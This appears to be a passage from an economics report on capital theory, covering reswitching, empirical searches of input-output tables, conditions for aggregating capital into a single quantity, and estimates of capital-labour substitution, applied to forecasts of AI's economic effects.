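| Rate of profit | Cost of I | Cost of II | Technique in use | Output per worker | Capital per worker | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
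| 25% | 9.1 | 8.8 | II | 0.143 | 0.114 | 80% |
| 50% | 10.5 | 10.5 | II, then I | 0.143, then 0.125 | 0.095, then 0.060 | 67%, then 76% |
| 75% | 12.1 | 12.3 | I | 0.125 | 0.057 | 66% |
| 100% | 14 | 14 | I, then II | 0.125, then 0.143 | 0.054, then 0.071 | 57%, then 50% |
| 150% | 18.5 | 17.5 | II | 0.143 | 0.057 | 40% |

Each row describes a separate economy that has long had the rate of profit shown. At 50 per cent, the wage is 1/10.5, or 0.0952. Capital per worker is (0.1429 − 0.0952)/0.5 = 0.095 with technique II and (0.1250 − 0.0952)/0.5 = 0.060 with technique I. When the rate of profit rises past this point, firms use less capital per worker and output per worker falls. Both match the textbook prediction.

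At a rate of profit of 100 per cent, the wage is 1/14, or 0.0714. Capital per worker is 0.1250 − 0.0714 = 0.054 with technique I and 0.1429 − 0.0714 = 0.071 with technique II. When the rate of profit rises past this point, firms switch from technique I to technique II and use a third more capital per worker, which is called reverse capital deepening. Output per worker also rises. Between switches, the value of capital per worker falls steadily as the rate of profit rises, so the reversal comes entirely from the change of technique.

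We can see why firms return to technique II by following an economy that changes over to it. Suppose 56 workers use technique I. In each period, 14 of them start 7 units of output and the other 42 finish the 7 units started two periods earlier. If the 14 starters change to technique II, they make 2 units that are ready one period later. Output stays at 7 in the period of the change, rises to 9 in the next, and drops to 2 in the one after that, because there is nothing left to finish. From then on, all 56 workers use technique II and output is 8.

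Compared with keeping technique I, the economy gains 2 units, then loses 5, then gains 1 in every later period. If the rate of profit is below 50 per cent, the permanent gain makes the change worthwhile. Above 100 per cent, the change is worthwhile because the loss comes a period after the gain of 2 and investors discount it heavily. Between the two rates, the loss of 5 outweighs the gains. An investment with an early gain, a later loss and a still later gain can break even at two different rates of interest, so firms can rationally choose it at both high and low rates.

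No formula of the form Y = F(K, L) can reproduce the table if K is the value of capital. Capital per worker is almost the same at a 75 per cent rate of profit as at 150 per cent, but output per worker differs, and labour's share is 66 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second.

An index number doesn't help either. The Cambridge economist David Champernowne proposed comparing techniques only at switches, the rates of profit where two techniques cost the same, and linking the comparisons into a chain. In Brown's example, the second technique needs three times as much capital as the first at one switch, and the third needs 6/5 as much as the second at another, so their quantities of capital are 1, 3 and 3.6. The method works as long as no technique becomes the cheapest again at another rate of profit after being replaced. In Samuelson's example, technique II does return. It has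 1.6 times as much capital per worker as technique I at the first switch and 1.33 times as much at the second. If technique II starts with an index of 1, technique I has an index of 0.625, and technique II has an index of 0.83 when it returns, although its unfinished goods are physically the same as before.

### Smooth substitution

Samuelson's example allows only two techniques, and one could object that real firms can adjust their methods in small steps. The economist Stephen Marglin showed in 1984 that exact reswitching is impossible if substitution is smooth. As Baqaee and Farhi explain his result, if the interest rate differs, at least one good must be made with a different mix of inputs. This is because any change in relative input prices leads some firms to adjust their methods at least slightly.

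But capital per worker can still rise with the interest rate rather than fall. Baqaee and Farhi give a smooth version of Samuelson's example in which the two techniques make slightly different goods and consumers can substitute between them. As the interest rate rises, spending shifts gradually from one good to the other and back. The ratios of capital to labour and of capital to output still rise over part of the range, much as they do in Samuelson's example.

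The two-industry economy with corn and machines shows another way in which this can happen. If m is the number of machines per worker, the value of capital per worker is p × m, and Carrasco Jiménez splits its response to the rate of profit into two parts:

dk/dr = (dp/dr) × m + (dm/dr) × p

The first term is the change in the price of machines, called the price Wicksell effect after the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. The second is the change in their number, called the real Wicksell effect. Smooth substitution may ensure that firms use fewer machines when the rate of profit rises, but it does not determine how the price changes. In the earlier example, where it takes four machines to build one, the price of a machine rises by 12.5 per cent when the rate of profit goes from 5 to 10 per cent. If the number of machines per worker fell by 5 per cent at the same time, the value of capital per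 worker would still rise by about 7 per cent. *Solving the Reswitching Paradox in the Sraffian Theory of Capital* (2019) attributes reversals in general to a price effect that outweighs the real one. This explanation fits the smooth case better than Samuelson's example, in which capital per worker jumps while the wage and rate of profit stay the same.

### What fails and what survives

Most importantly, this dependence undermines the demand curve for capital as a whole, which was supposed to slope downwards so that the interest rate could balance demand against supply. In Samuelson's example, firms use less capital per worker when the rate falls from just above 100 per cent to just below it. The blog post *reswitching with smooth production* (2012) quotes a later passage in which Samuelson wrote that, before reading Robinson, he had wrongly assumed that output per worker must fall as the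 interest rate rises.

The same reversal affects the demand for labour. When the rate of profit rises past 100 per cent, the wage falls below 0.071 and firms switch from a technique that needs 8 workers per unit of output to one that needs 7, so they use less labour per unit even though it has become cheaper. Schefold (2023), in *The rarity of reswitching explained*, points out that if such cases were as common as the normal ones, nobody could say whether lower wages would reduce unemployment. He thinks they are rare in practice, but agrees that their possibility alone makes it impossible to derive a demand curve for capital from pure theory.

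Economists also cannot rank techniques by capital intensity in a way that predicts which one firms will choose. Mises Daily goes further and concludes that nobody can tell which technique is more capital-intensive without knowing the interest rate. Whether that is true in this example depends on the unit used to measure capital. Technique II has more capital per worker at every rate of profit if capital is measured in output, but only at rates below 200 per cent if it is measured in labour time, as Robinson preferred. Whichever technique one calls more capital-intensive, firms switch to it at one of the two switch points as the rate of profit rises, which is the opposite of what the ranking would predict.

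Baqaee and Farhi note that a model with a single K could match the value of capital, capital's share of income and the share of output invested in any one steady state of an economy like this, but not across steady states with different interest rates. This is a serious limitation for a forecast that starts from today's figures and then lets the return on capital rise or fall a long way.

The wage still falls as the rate of profit rises. In the example, it falls continuously, including at the second switch, and Brown reports that this inverse relationship holds under very general conditions. Firms still minimise their costs, and a fall in the price of one input still gives them a reason to use more of it.

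The example also does not cast doubt on the marginal products of individual machines. If a factory can vary the number of lathes it uses while everything else stays the same, the extra output from one more lathe is well defined, and under competition it still equals the lathe's rental. Wicksell drew this distinction in a 1905 letter to Alfred Marshall, long before the dispute began. Harcourt quotes him as writing that the marginal productivity theory of interest was "true individually but not in respect of the whole capital of society".

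## How often reversals of capital intensity occur in real economies

Most economists who use a single K accept that reverse capital deepening can happen, but think it too rare to matter. *The Aggregate Production Function is NOT Neoclassical* (Zambelli, 2017) quotes the economist Sato, who defended this view in 1974. Sato believed in a "not-too-small world" where a lower interest rate always goes with more capital per worker, and left it to the critics to show that this world was imaginary. In 2001 the historian of economics Mark Blaug complained that nobody had found reswitching in even a "quasi-realistic" model. Joan Robinson thought the search pointless, because real economies do not move along a list of known techniques as the rate of profit changes. Others have searched, using statistical offices' records of what industries buy from each other.

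### Searching input-output tables

An input-output table shows how much each industry buys from every other industry in a year. Dividing these purchases by the industry's output gives a recipe, for example the steel, rubber and labour that go into a unit of cars. Under competition, the price of each good is then:

price = (1 + r) × cost of inputs + w × labour

where r is the rate of profit and w the wage. The cost of inputs is multiplied by 1 + r, and not by r as with the everlasting machines of the previous section, because production uses these inputs up within the year.

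Several studies between 1970 and 1991 calculated wage-profit curves from such tables, for countries including Germany, the United States and Yugoslavia, and found no reswitching. Han and Schefold (2005), in *An Empirical Investigation of Paradoxes*, argue that these studies left out most of the available techniques because they compared only whole tables, such as all the methods of 1980 with all the methods of 1990. Old or new methods of making steel can each be combined with old or new methods of making cars, and each combination is a separate technique. Two tables with two industries therefore contain four techniques, and two tables with 33 industries contain 2^33, or about 8.6 billion.

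There are too many curves to draw, so Han and Schefold used linear programming to find the combination that pays the highest wage at each rate of profit. These combinations form the frontier. Han and Schefold raised the rate in steps of one percentage point, and whenever an industry changed its method, they compared capital per worker before and after the switch. Both techniques have the same prices at a switch, so any difference comes from the goods used and not from their valuation.

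They had 32 tables from nine rich countries, covering 1968 to 1990, and compared every table with every other. The 496 pairs produced 4,389 switches, about nine per pair:

| Capital per worker in the economy as the rate of profit rises | Labour per unit of output in the industry that switches | Switches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | 4,229 | 96.35% |
| Falls | Falls | 100 | 2.28% |
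| Rises | Rises | 32 | 0.73% |
| Rises | Falls | 28 | 0.64% |

The first row matches the textbook prediction. The last two rows show reverse capital deepening, which accounts for 60 cases, or 1.37 per cent of switches. The 3.65 per cent in Han and Schefold's summary also includes the second row, where one industry saves labour even though labour has become cheaper, but capital per worker in the whole economy still falls.

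Han and Schefold found one case of reswitching, which was enough to answer Blaug. It combines German and Canadian methods of 1990. Canadian methods of making rubber and plastic products are cheapest at profit rates up to 64 per cent, German methods from 65 to 69 per cent, and Canadian methods again at 70 per cent. Another sector also changes methods in between, but Han and Schefold disregard this because the sector serves only as a statistical correction.

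The count of reversals drops from 60 to 25 if the calculation includes three more sectors, which mostly contain government services and statistical discrepancies. Han and Schefold reject, at the 1 per cent significance level, the hypothesis that the true share of reversals is below 1 per cent. But their test treats the switches as independent, although each table appears in 31 pairs. The reversals can also be tiny. In the one they print in full, from British tables for 1979 and 1984, capital per worker rises by 0.2 per cent.

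Although few switches are reversals, a larger share of economies could have one. If every reversal occurred in a different pair of tables, 12 per cent of the pairs would contain one. Han and Schefold also searched only part of the range of profit rates, so they may have missed some reversals.

### Two definitions of a reversal

Zambelli uses a larger set of production methods, from 30 countries with 31 industries each, and is much more critical. He checks, among other things, whether capital per worker falls as the rate of profit rises and whether prices move steadily in one direction. He concludes that the standard assumptions do not hold and that models built on them describe "something that does not exist".

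The two results conflict mainly because Zambelli counts every stretch of the frontier where the value of capital per worker, relative to output, rises with the rate of profit, while Han and Schefold count only rises at a switch of technique. Between switches, the methods stay the same but prices change, which is the price Wicksell effect described in the previous section. Schefold reports that when Jakob Kalb recounted Zambelli's frontiers using Han and Schefold's definition, fewer than 2 per cent of switches were reversals, much as in the earlier study.

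The narrower count is the relevant one for whether lower wages lead firms to adopt methods that use more labour. The wider count matters more for a model in which K is the value of capital, because a rise in K distorts the model's results whatever its cause. Unlike the comparison at a switch, the wider count also depends on the goods in which prices and wages are measured. Han and Schefold say that the absence of reversals would not be enough to justify an aggregate production function. Justifying one requires straight wage-profit curves, and they note that capital per worker always varies to some extent along the actual curves.

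### Why the curves are nearly straight

*Best techniques leave little room for substitution* (Kersting and Schefold, 2021) reports that curves calculated from real tables are never straight but bend less than the critics expected. Schefold explains this with the mathematics of large random matrices. If we trace a product's inputs, then the inputs of those inputs, and so on, the mix soon becomes almost the same for every product, provided there are many industries and their purchases are random enough. A change in the rate of profit then affects the cost of all these indirect inputs in the same proportion.

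In the limiting case, the wage-profit curve is:

w = 1 / [a × (1 + R)/(R − r) + b]

R is the maximum rate of profit, at which the wage is zero. The number a measures the part of labour costs that follows the common mix, and b measures the rest. If b is zero, the formula becomes the straight line w = (R − r)/[a × (1 + R)]. Schefold argues that b will be close to zero if the way industries' labour needs deviate from the common pattern is unrelated to the way the basket of goods used to measure wages deviates from it. If b is small, the curve is still nearly straight. With R = 100 per cent, a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the wage at a profit rate of 50 per cent is 0.476, about 5 per cent above the straight line between the ends of the curve.

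Industries do not buy their inputs at random, however. Han and Schefold had earlier warned against using random tables to calculate the odds of reswitching. Steelmakers buy no cherries, for example, so that entry in the table is zero, and such zeros are an important feature of any large table.

Schefold's 2023 paper drops the earlier assumption of randomness and proves that, when one industry can choose between two methods, the probability of reswitching tends to zero as the number of industries grows. The result holds under several alternative assumptions, one of which is that only a small fraction of relative prices change direction as the rate of profit rises. Most studies of models with two or three industries also found low probabilities, though Petri estimated a much higher one. The theorems cover only one choice of method, and Schefold leaves open whether at least one of the many choices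 in a large economy would produce a reversal.

### Few techniques reach the frontier

Han and Schefold also found, surprisingly, that only about ten of the billions of possible techniques appeared on each frontier. Kersting and Schefold explain why, and their explanation undermines the aggregate production function even if reversals never happen.

Kersting and Schefold begin with straight wage curves, as Samuelson did in 1962. Techniques then differ only in their output per worker, which is the wage at a zero rate of profit, and their maximum rate of profit. Samuelson's diagram implied that techniques with higher output per worker have lower maximum rates of profit, so nearly every technique is best at some rate of profit. Kersting and Schefold instead assume that output per worker and the maximum rate of profit are unrelated.

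Now rank the techniques by output per worker. The first is certainly on the frontier. The second can be there only if its maximum rate of profit is higher than the first's, which has a probability of 1/2. The third must beat both, with a probability of 1/3. For s techniques, the expected number on the frontier is therefore at most

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/s ≈ ln s

Some of these drop out because a later technique overtakes them, and Kersting proves that the expected number left on the frontier is about (2/3) × ln s, where s is the number of possible techniques. Combining the methods of ten countries across 100 industries gives 10^100 possible techniques, of which only about 150 would reach the frontier. Most of these would matter only when wages or profits are close to zero. If the maximum rate of profit is 100 per cent, the expected number of switches between profit rates of 3 and 20 per cent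 is 0.7, however many techniques exist.

A single technique would then often be best over the whole range of realistic profit rates. Suppose it produces one unit of output per worker with capital worth one unit. The owners of capital receive 3 per cent of income at a 3 per cent rate of profit, and 20 per cent at a 20 per cent rate. K, L and Y are the same in both cases, so we cannot work out the share from a production function. In Solow's model, the marginal product of capital determines the share, but here the marginal product could be anything between the two rates.

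Kersting and Schefold use 2014 input-output tables for France, Germany, the United States, Britain and Italy. In a sample of 10,000 combinations of methods, capital per worker varies along the frontier by a factor of only 1.44. In samples from five or ten countries, techniques with higher output per worker also tend to have a higher maximum rate of profit, with a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4. This is the opposite of the pattern in Samuelson's diagram. In their simulations, a smooth textbook frontier appears only when this correlation is strongly negative.

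The factor of 1.44 is less certain than the theorem. The test replaces each curve with a straight line between its two ends and samples only 10,000 of the roughly 5 × 10^37 available combinations. The frontier consists of extreme cases, which a random sample will usually miss. Zambelli and colleagues calculated a frontier from 30 countries' tables and found 63 techniques on it, close to the 70 that the formula predicts, but Kersting and Schefold see no clear clustering at its ends. The lack of clear clustering leaves more room for substitution at ordinary profit rates than their main result suggests.

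### What the tables leave out

The most serious gap in Han and Schefold's data is the lack of comparable figures for fixed capital, the stocks of machines and buildings. "Capital" in their study therefore means the materials and services that industries use up in a year, which makes the possible rates of profit implausibly high. Both the reswitching case and the British reversal occur at rates above 60 per cent, which no economy earns on its whole capital stock.

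Including durable machines could also complicate the method. Vienneau, who writes a blog on capital theory, gives an example with durable machines and scarce land in which the technique with the highest wage is not always the cheapest. The cheapest technique's wage curve also crosses another technique's at a point where firms would not switch, so counting crossings would give the wrong number of switches.

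The production recipes are approximate because Han and Schefold treat sums of money as physical quantities and measure labour by wage costs, so an industry with low pay can look as if it needs few workers. Some of their older tables imply that outdated methods outperform newer ones, and Han and Schefold take this as a sign of errors in the data.

Kersting and Schefold also assume that any industry can adopt another country's method. They acknowledge that geography and institutions rule out many combinations of methods, and that the techniques that look best on paper are the most doubtful because they differ most from any in use. Excluding infeasible combinations would change the frontier and could change the number of reversals.

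Finally, the calculations use the same rate of profit for every industry. In another of Vienneau's examples, with three industries, a reversal occurs only when the corn industry's rate of profit is between about half and 13 times that of the other two. The number of reversals found can therefore depend on how much market power each industry has.

### What past methods can tell us about AI

The newest tables in these studies cover 2014. Han and Schefold warn that new goods can make even one country's tables incomparable within 20 years, since the older ones contain no laptops or mobile phones. Likewise, the methods recorded in 2014 for producing legal or accounting services do not include using AI for most of the work.

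The finding that 1 or 2 per cent of switches are reversals applies to choices between methods that similar countries have used. German and Canadian factories differ in many details, but both employ people throughout. Replacing most of an office's staff with computation is a much larger change, and we cannot tell from old tables whether such changes produce reversals more or less often.

Schefold's theorems do not apply to economies with a fully automated industry. They assume that every industry employs some labour, and one theorem also assumes that a new method uses at least some minimum fraction of the labour that the old method used.

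The narrow range of capital per worker also concerns only substitution among known methods, so we cannot use it to estimate how much labour AI will replace. It does suggest that a tenfold rise in capital per worker, as in the example at the start of this report, would have to come mainly from new methods. A forecaster who predicted such a rise by moving along a production function fitted to past data would then be treating technical change as ordinary substitution.

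Researchers could run the same search on AI-intensive methods once they have data on the inputs those methods use, but they would need to include fixed capital, which Han and Schefold call probably the most important extension of their work. Without it, they would count a data centre's electricity as capital but not its processors.

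## When different machines can be added into one quantity

Even if reversals never happened, economists would still need a way to add lathes to servers. Adding them by value makes the total depend on the rate of profit. The alternative is a physical index, a number K that depends only on how many machines of each kind exist. Suppose there are two kinds of machine, in quantities B and M, and L workers. An index exists if we can write the production function as

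F(B, M, L) = G(K(B, M), L)

Anyone who knows K and L can then work out output and the wage without knowing which machines make up K.

### Leontief's condition

In 1947 the economist Wassily Leontief proved that different machines can be combined into a single index if and only if the rate at which one machine can replace another, with output unchanged, does not depend on the amount of labour. This rate is the ratio of the two machines' marginal products.

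In Brown's example, 10 workers can make 100 units with either three machines of one kind and one of another, or two of the first kind and three of the second. An index can count the two sets of machines as the same quantity of capital if they also produce equal amounts with 20 workers, but not if one set produces more than the other when workers are added.

Solow discussed this condition in his 1955 reply to Robinson. It holds for brick and wooden buildings, which are nearly the same thing, but probably not for bulldozers and lorries. According to Felipe and McCombie, he conceded that it would "not often be even approximately satisfied in the real world". He identified one useful exception, production in two stages. If two kinds of generator produce electricity, and workers use only the electricity, then generating capacity is an index of both kinds of generator.

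The machines in a data centre may come close to meeting the conditions for being added into one quantity. The processors, memory and cooling equipment together produce computing capacity with few staff, and the rest of the economy uses only that capacity. This would justify measuring them as a single quantity of compute, but not adding compute to lorries.

### Machines that replace workers

Now let B stand for buildings and tools, which people work with, and M for machines that do a worker's job:

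Y = B^½ × (L + M)^½

One unit of M replaces one worker, and both need buildings and tools. *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth* (Prettner, 2017) uses a model of this type, in which ordinary capital complements labour and "automation capital" is a perfect substitute for it.

The marginal product of M is ½ × (B/(L+M))^½, and that of B is ½ × ((L+M)/B)^½. Dividing the first by the second gives the rate at which M replaces B:

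B/(L + M)

The value of an extra unit of M relative to an extra unit of B depends on the amount of labour, L. With 100 units of B, no M and 100 workers, an extra unit of M adds as much output as an extra unit of B. With 400 workers, it adds only a quarter as much as an extra unit of B, because labour is already plentiful. Leontief's condition therefore fails, so no index K(B, M) exists.

The next table shows what happens when an economy with 100 workers adds 100 machines:

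| Addition | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (B = 100, M = 0) | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 100 of B | 141 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 100 of M | 141 | 0.35 | 25% |
| 50 of each | 150 | 0.50 | 33% |

The second and third rows have the same output and the same number of workers, so an index would have to give them the same K, and G(K, L) would then give them the same wage. But the wage in one is twice the wage in the other, whatever weights the index puts on B and M. A forecaster who knew only that investment had raised output by 41 per cent could not tell whether wages had risen by 41 per cent or fallen by 29 per cent.

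Unlike in the models with a single K, accumulating capital can lower the wage here, even though technology stays the same.

### Hicks's condition

The British economist John Hicks gave a condition on prices instead of technology. As Brown explains it, economists can treat a collection of goods as a single commodity as long as the goods' relative prices stay fixed. For machines, the relevant price is the user cost, the yearly cost of using one. In its simplest form, this is the purchase price multiplied by the sum of the rate of return and the rate of wear.

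If a unit of saved output can become one unit of either B or M, and both wear out equally fast, their user costs are always equal. Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, criticise Prettner's analysis on a related point. Savers regard the two kinds of capital as perfect substitutes for storing wealth, so both must earn the same rate of return. Heer and Irmen argue that neglecting this invalidates Prettner's main findings.

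If owners divide their capital so that B and M earn the same, we can find output from the simple total K = B + M. As long as K is smaller than L, buildings and tools earn more and nobody buys M. Once K exceeds L, owners keep B equal to L + M, which means that B = (K + L)/2. Substituting this into the production function gives:

Y = K^½ × L^½ when K is at most L

Y = (K + L)/2 when K is greater than L

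A single K exists under Hicks's condition, but the formula changes once owners start buying M. An economist who had data only from the first stage would find that a Cobb-Douglas function fitted them perfectly. For K = 200, that function predicts a wage of 0.71 and a labour share of 50 per cent (the second row of the table), but the actual wage would be 0.50 and the share 33 per cent (the last row). Once owners are buying M, the economy behaves like the model with perfect substitution, in which wages stay constant and labour's share falls towards zero. We could derive the correct formula only because we started from two kinds of machine.

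The formula also changes whenever relative user costs change. If M cost a quarter as much as B, capital worth 200 would produce 225 units of output, and the wage would be 0.25.

Relative user costs can change even if purchase prices do not. Suppose a building loses 2 per cent of its value each year and a processor loses 25 per cent. At a 2 per cent rate of return, $100 of building costs $4 a year to use and $100 of processor costs $27, almost seven times as much. At a 10 per cent rate of return, the costs are $12 and $35, a ratio of only about three. A forecast in which AI greatly raises the return on capital therefore violates Hicks's condition unless all capital loses value at similar rates.

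Purchase prices usually depend on the rate of return too, as the example of corn and machines showed. Brown and Chang found that the ratios between these prices stay the same when the rate of return changes if labour's share of costs is the same in every industry. Samuelson needed nearly the same assumption in 1962.

### Fisher's theorem

Firms do not all produce in the same way. In 1948 André Nataf showed that economists can add up firms' capital and labour under all circumstances only if each firm's output is the sum of a part that depends only on capital and a part that depends only on labour. More workers would then add nothing to what a machine can produce.

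Franklin Fisher, an economist at MIT, thought that Nataf had answered the wrong question. A production function gives the most that an economy can produce from its inputs, so one should assume that workers are already in the firms where they produce most. Fisher (1981), in *Aggregate Production Functions*, restates the theorem that he derived from this idea in 1965. Suppose firms make the same good with constant returns to scale, each has its own kind of machine, and workers can move between firms. A capital index exists if and only if the firms have the same production function apart from a number that measures the efficiency of their capital:

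output of firm j = F(b_j × k_j, l_j)

Here k_j is the firm's number of machines, l_j is its number of workers and b_j is the efficiency of its machines. This is sufficient because workers move until their marginal product is the same at every firm, which happens when they all have the same number of workers per efficiency-adjusted machine. Total output is then F(K, L), where K is the sum of b_j × k_j over all firms.

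Forecasters make the same assumption when they count a chip that does twice the work as two chips. The assumption is reasonable for two generations of a processor that do the same jobs. But if one firm employs people and another is fully automated, adding machines to the first makes its workers more productive and raises the wage, while adding machines to the second does not, so no efficiency factor can convert one firm's machines into the other's.

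Fisher also asked whether it would help if machines, too, could move between firms, for instance through second-hand markets. It helps if there is only one kind of machine, because one can count them. With several kinds, each firm must still have an index, and firms must either all have the same index or all combine their index with labour in the same way. In the economy with B and M, no firm has an index, so moving machines between firms would not produce one.

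Totals for labour and output raise similar problems, as Fisher found in *The Existence of Aggregate Production Functions* (1969). Under his assumptions, a labour total requires that firms do not specialise in particular kinds of worker, and an output total requires every firm to make the same basket of goods. A forecast that adds accountants and nurses into one quantity of labour needs a justification just as much as one that adds processors and lorries into one quantity of capital.

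### Why aggregation usually fails

Baqaee and Farhi cover these cases with a single condition, which they call Proposition 11. Take a group of inputs that an economist would like to merge, such as all kinds of machine. Economists can merge them if and only if

σ_hf = σ_hg

for every pair of inputs f and g in the group, every input h outside it, and every possible combination of input supplies. Here σ_hf is the elasticity of substitution between h and f in the economy as a whole. In other words, labour must be equally easy to substitute for every kind of machine. In the example, labour's elasticity of substitution is infinite with M but finite with B.

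Baqaee and Farhi conclude that this condition "generically" fails, meaning that it holds only by coincidence. If an economy does satisfy it, adding one producer, however small, that uses only labour and one kind of machine is enough to break it. The resulting error can be small or large. A single K will give almost the right answers if labour is almost equally easy to substitute for all machines. The error is likely to be large when some machines replace workers and others require workers, as forecasts about AI usually describe.

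A model can give AI its own symbol and still treat it as ordinary capital. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) lists AI capital separately from traditional capital, but its production function has the same elasticity of substitution between all three inputs. One could therefore merge the two kinds of capital without changing output or labour's marginal product, and more of either always makes labour more productive. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) assumes that traditional capital complements cognitive work more than manual work, while AI capital does the opposite. The two kinds of capital therefore move the gap between cognitive and manual wages in opposite directions, so they cannot be added into one quantity.

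*IT and Beyond* (Wilson 2007) provides some direct evidence on Leontief's condition from large American firms' investment in 20 types of capital in 1998. Wilson rejected the hypothesis that none of the 190 pairs of types had a joint effect on output beyond their separate effects (p < 0.001). High-tech equipment tended to complement low-tech equipment and to substitute for other high-tech equipment. The condition allows machines to complement each other as long as labour does not affect the trade-off between them, so Wilson goes too far in taking these results as evidence against any single measure of capital.

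Wilson also found that software contributed less to output, relative to other capital, in firms with more workers, so he calls it the most labour-saving type. Metalworking machinery, lorries and general-purpose machinery were the least labour-saving. This is the pattern in the example with B and M, and it does violate Leontief's condition. But he had detailed investment data for only one year, so he could not fully separate the effect of a firm's equipment on its productivity from the effect of its productivity on what it bought.

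### Deriving the aggregate

Baqaee and Farhi's response is to stop looking for a single K. They include as many inputs as are needed to describe technology and define the aggregate production function as the most output that an economy can make from all of them:

Y = F(L1, L2, …, LN)

Each L is the quantity of one input, which may be a type of worker or of machine. The properties of F, including the elasticities of substitution between inputs, are derived from what producers buy from each other and how easily each can change its methods, rather than from a form chosen in advance. If a group of producers, like the power stations in Solow's example, uses inputs that nobody else uses and sells a single product, the approach also allows the whole group to be replaced with its own production function.

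The derived function can look very different from the ones that firms use. In a 1955 example by Hendrik Houthakker, every firm needs fixed amounts of capital and labour per unit of output, so no firm can substitute one for the other. When the wage rises, the firms that use the most labour per unit close. If firms' capacities follow a Pareto distribution, total output follows a Cobb-Douglas function, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Brown points out that the function shifts when the distribution does, and that Leontief's condition is needed again with more than two inputs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) applies Houthakker's method to firms that use AI, and derives an economy-wide function from their fixed input requirements. It fixes the total capital stock at 1, which avoids the problem of measuring K.

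Baqaee and Farhi's method has two main restrictions. First, people must divide their spending between goods in the same proportions whatever their income, since otherwise there may be no single quantity of output. Second, the economy must have no distortions, such as taxes or monopoly profits. Baqaee and Farhi have other methods for economies that don't meet these restrictions, but the slopes of an aggregate production function then no longer give each input's share of income. Both restrictions are a problem for forecasts about AI, in which incomes may multiply and a few companies may supply most of the compute.

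The function also takes the supply of each machine as given, although investors decide how many to build. Baqaee and Malmberg (2025), in *Long-Run Comparative Statics*, extend the approach to economies with any number of capital goods, each with its own rate of return, wear and user cost, and allow for taxes and monopoly pricing. They treat a machine as a good that firms buy at a markup. In an economy that grows at rate g, maintaining a stock of machines that wears out at rate d takes investment of g + d per unit each year, while users pay r + d. The markup is the ratio of the two:

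(r + d)/(g + d)

If r is 8 per cent, d is 10 per cent and g is 2 per cent, users pay 1.5 times what it costs to maintain the stock.

Baqaee and Malmberg use this method to show which industries matter most for capital accumulation. Construction sales equal 15.4 per cent of world consumption, but a 1 per cent rise in construction productivity would raise long-run consumption by about 0.4 per cent, because so much investment consists of buildings. A model with a single capital stock and one kind of output cannot show this. But their method compares economies that grow at a constant rate, so it does not apply while AI is making growth accelerate.

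### When a single K is good enough

A single K works well if the mix of machines hardly changes. If B and M always grow in the same proportion, we can infer the quantity of M from the quantity of B, even though no general index exists. Similarly, Hicks's condition may hold roughly for certain kinds of machine or over certain periods. If two user costs follow the same trend over decades but move differently from year to year, a combined total is suitable only for long-run questions. Brown prefers Hicks's approach to Leontief's and Fisher's because small departures from fixed relative prices cause only limited error.

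The good fit of aggregate production functions to twentieth-century data does not show that a single K existed. Fisher created artificial economies in which he knew that no aggregate production function existed, and fitted Cobb-Douglas functions to their data. Felipe and McCombie report that the functions still gave good results as long as labour's share happened to be roughly constant. Past fit also gives little reassurance about the future described in many AI forecasts, in which labour's share may change a lot. Fisher, Solow and James Kearl nonetheless wrote in 1977 that aggregate functions were often "too useful to pass up", and advised economists to use them cautiously.

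Baqaee and Farhi show that any group of inputs can be merged into a single K by weighting each by its share of income, with negligible error in output if the changes are small. But this does not extend to wages. In the example, B and M earn the same at the start, so they get equal weights. Adding one unit of either raises output from 100 to 100.5, but one more unit of B raises the wage from 0.5000 to 0.5025, while one more unit of M lowers it to 0.4975. A model with a single K would predict the same wage change in both cases, so it would get the direction wrong in one of them, however small the investment.

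## Whether past estimates of substitution between capital and labour apply to AI

Forecasts with a single K also need a value for σ, because more capital raises capital's share of income only if σ is above 1. Most estimates from past data are below 1. But σ is an average over many producers and many kinds of machine, rather than a fixed property of technology. AI may change both the producers and the machines, so these estimates may not apply to it.

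### What published studies have found

Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, collected 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017, and estimate that the long-run elasticity for the whole US economy is between 0.45 and 0.87. They reject a value of 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, and find that the elasticity in most industries does not differ significantly from that of the whole economy.

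Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, derive a lower elasticity of substitution from a larger collection of 3,186 estimates in 121 studies. The estimates average 0.9, but the paper puts the average at 0.3 after correcting for publication bias, comparisons between countries, and studies that ignore the condition linking the rental price of capital to its marginal product.

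Even if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is certainly below 1, its exact value matters when capital per worker changes a lot. If capital per worker rises tenfold, capital's share of income falls from 33 per cent to 26 per cent with a σ of 0.87, to 3 per cent with 0.45, and to 0.2 per cent with 0.3.

Knoblach and colleagues find that estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, differ mainly because studies model technical change differently. Capital's and labour's shares of income depend on capital per worker after adjusting for efficiency. If capital per worker doubles and the shares do not change, σ could be 1. It could equally be 0.5 or 2 if technology also made labour twice as efficient relative to capital, because efficiency-adjusted capital per worker would not have changed. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that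 data over time on output, inputs and marginal products cannot separate these explanations, as Oberfield and Raval (2021) recount in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*. Researchers therefore have to add an assumption about technical change or find another source of information. Depending on their choices, they have found values from about 0.5 to 1.6. The highest is from Thomas Piketty, who used a σ above 1 to explain why labour's share had fallen.

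### The accounting-identity critique

A more radical objection is that many production functions fitted to economic data contain no information about technology. National accounts divide value added, which is output minus purchased materials, into wages and profits:

Y = wL + rK

Here K is the value of capital and r is the average rate of profit. The equation is true by definition, whether or not a production function exists. If a is capital's share, then rK = aY and wL = (1−a)Y. Both rK/a and wL/(1−a) therefore equal Y, and so does the first raised to the power a times the second raised to the power 1−a:

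Y = (rK/a)^a × (wL/(1−a))^(1−a)

We can rearrange this as:

Y = T × K^a × L^(1−a), where T = (r/a)^a × (w/(1−a))^(1−a)

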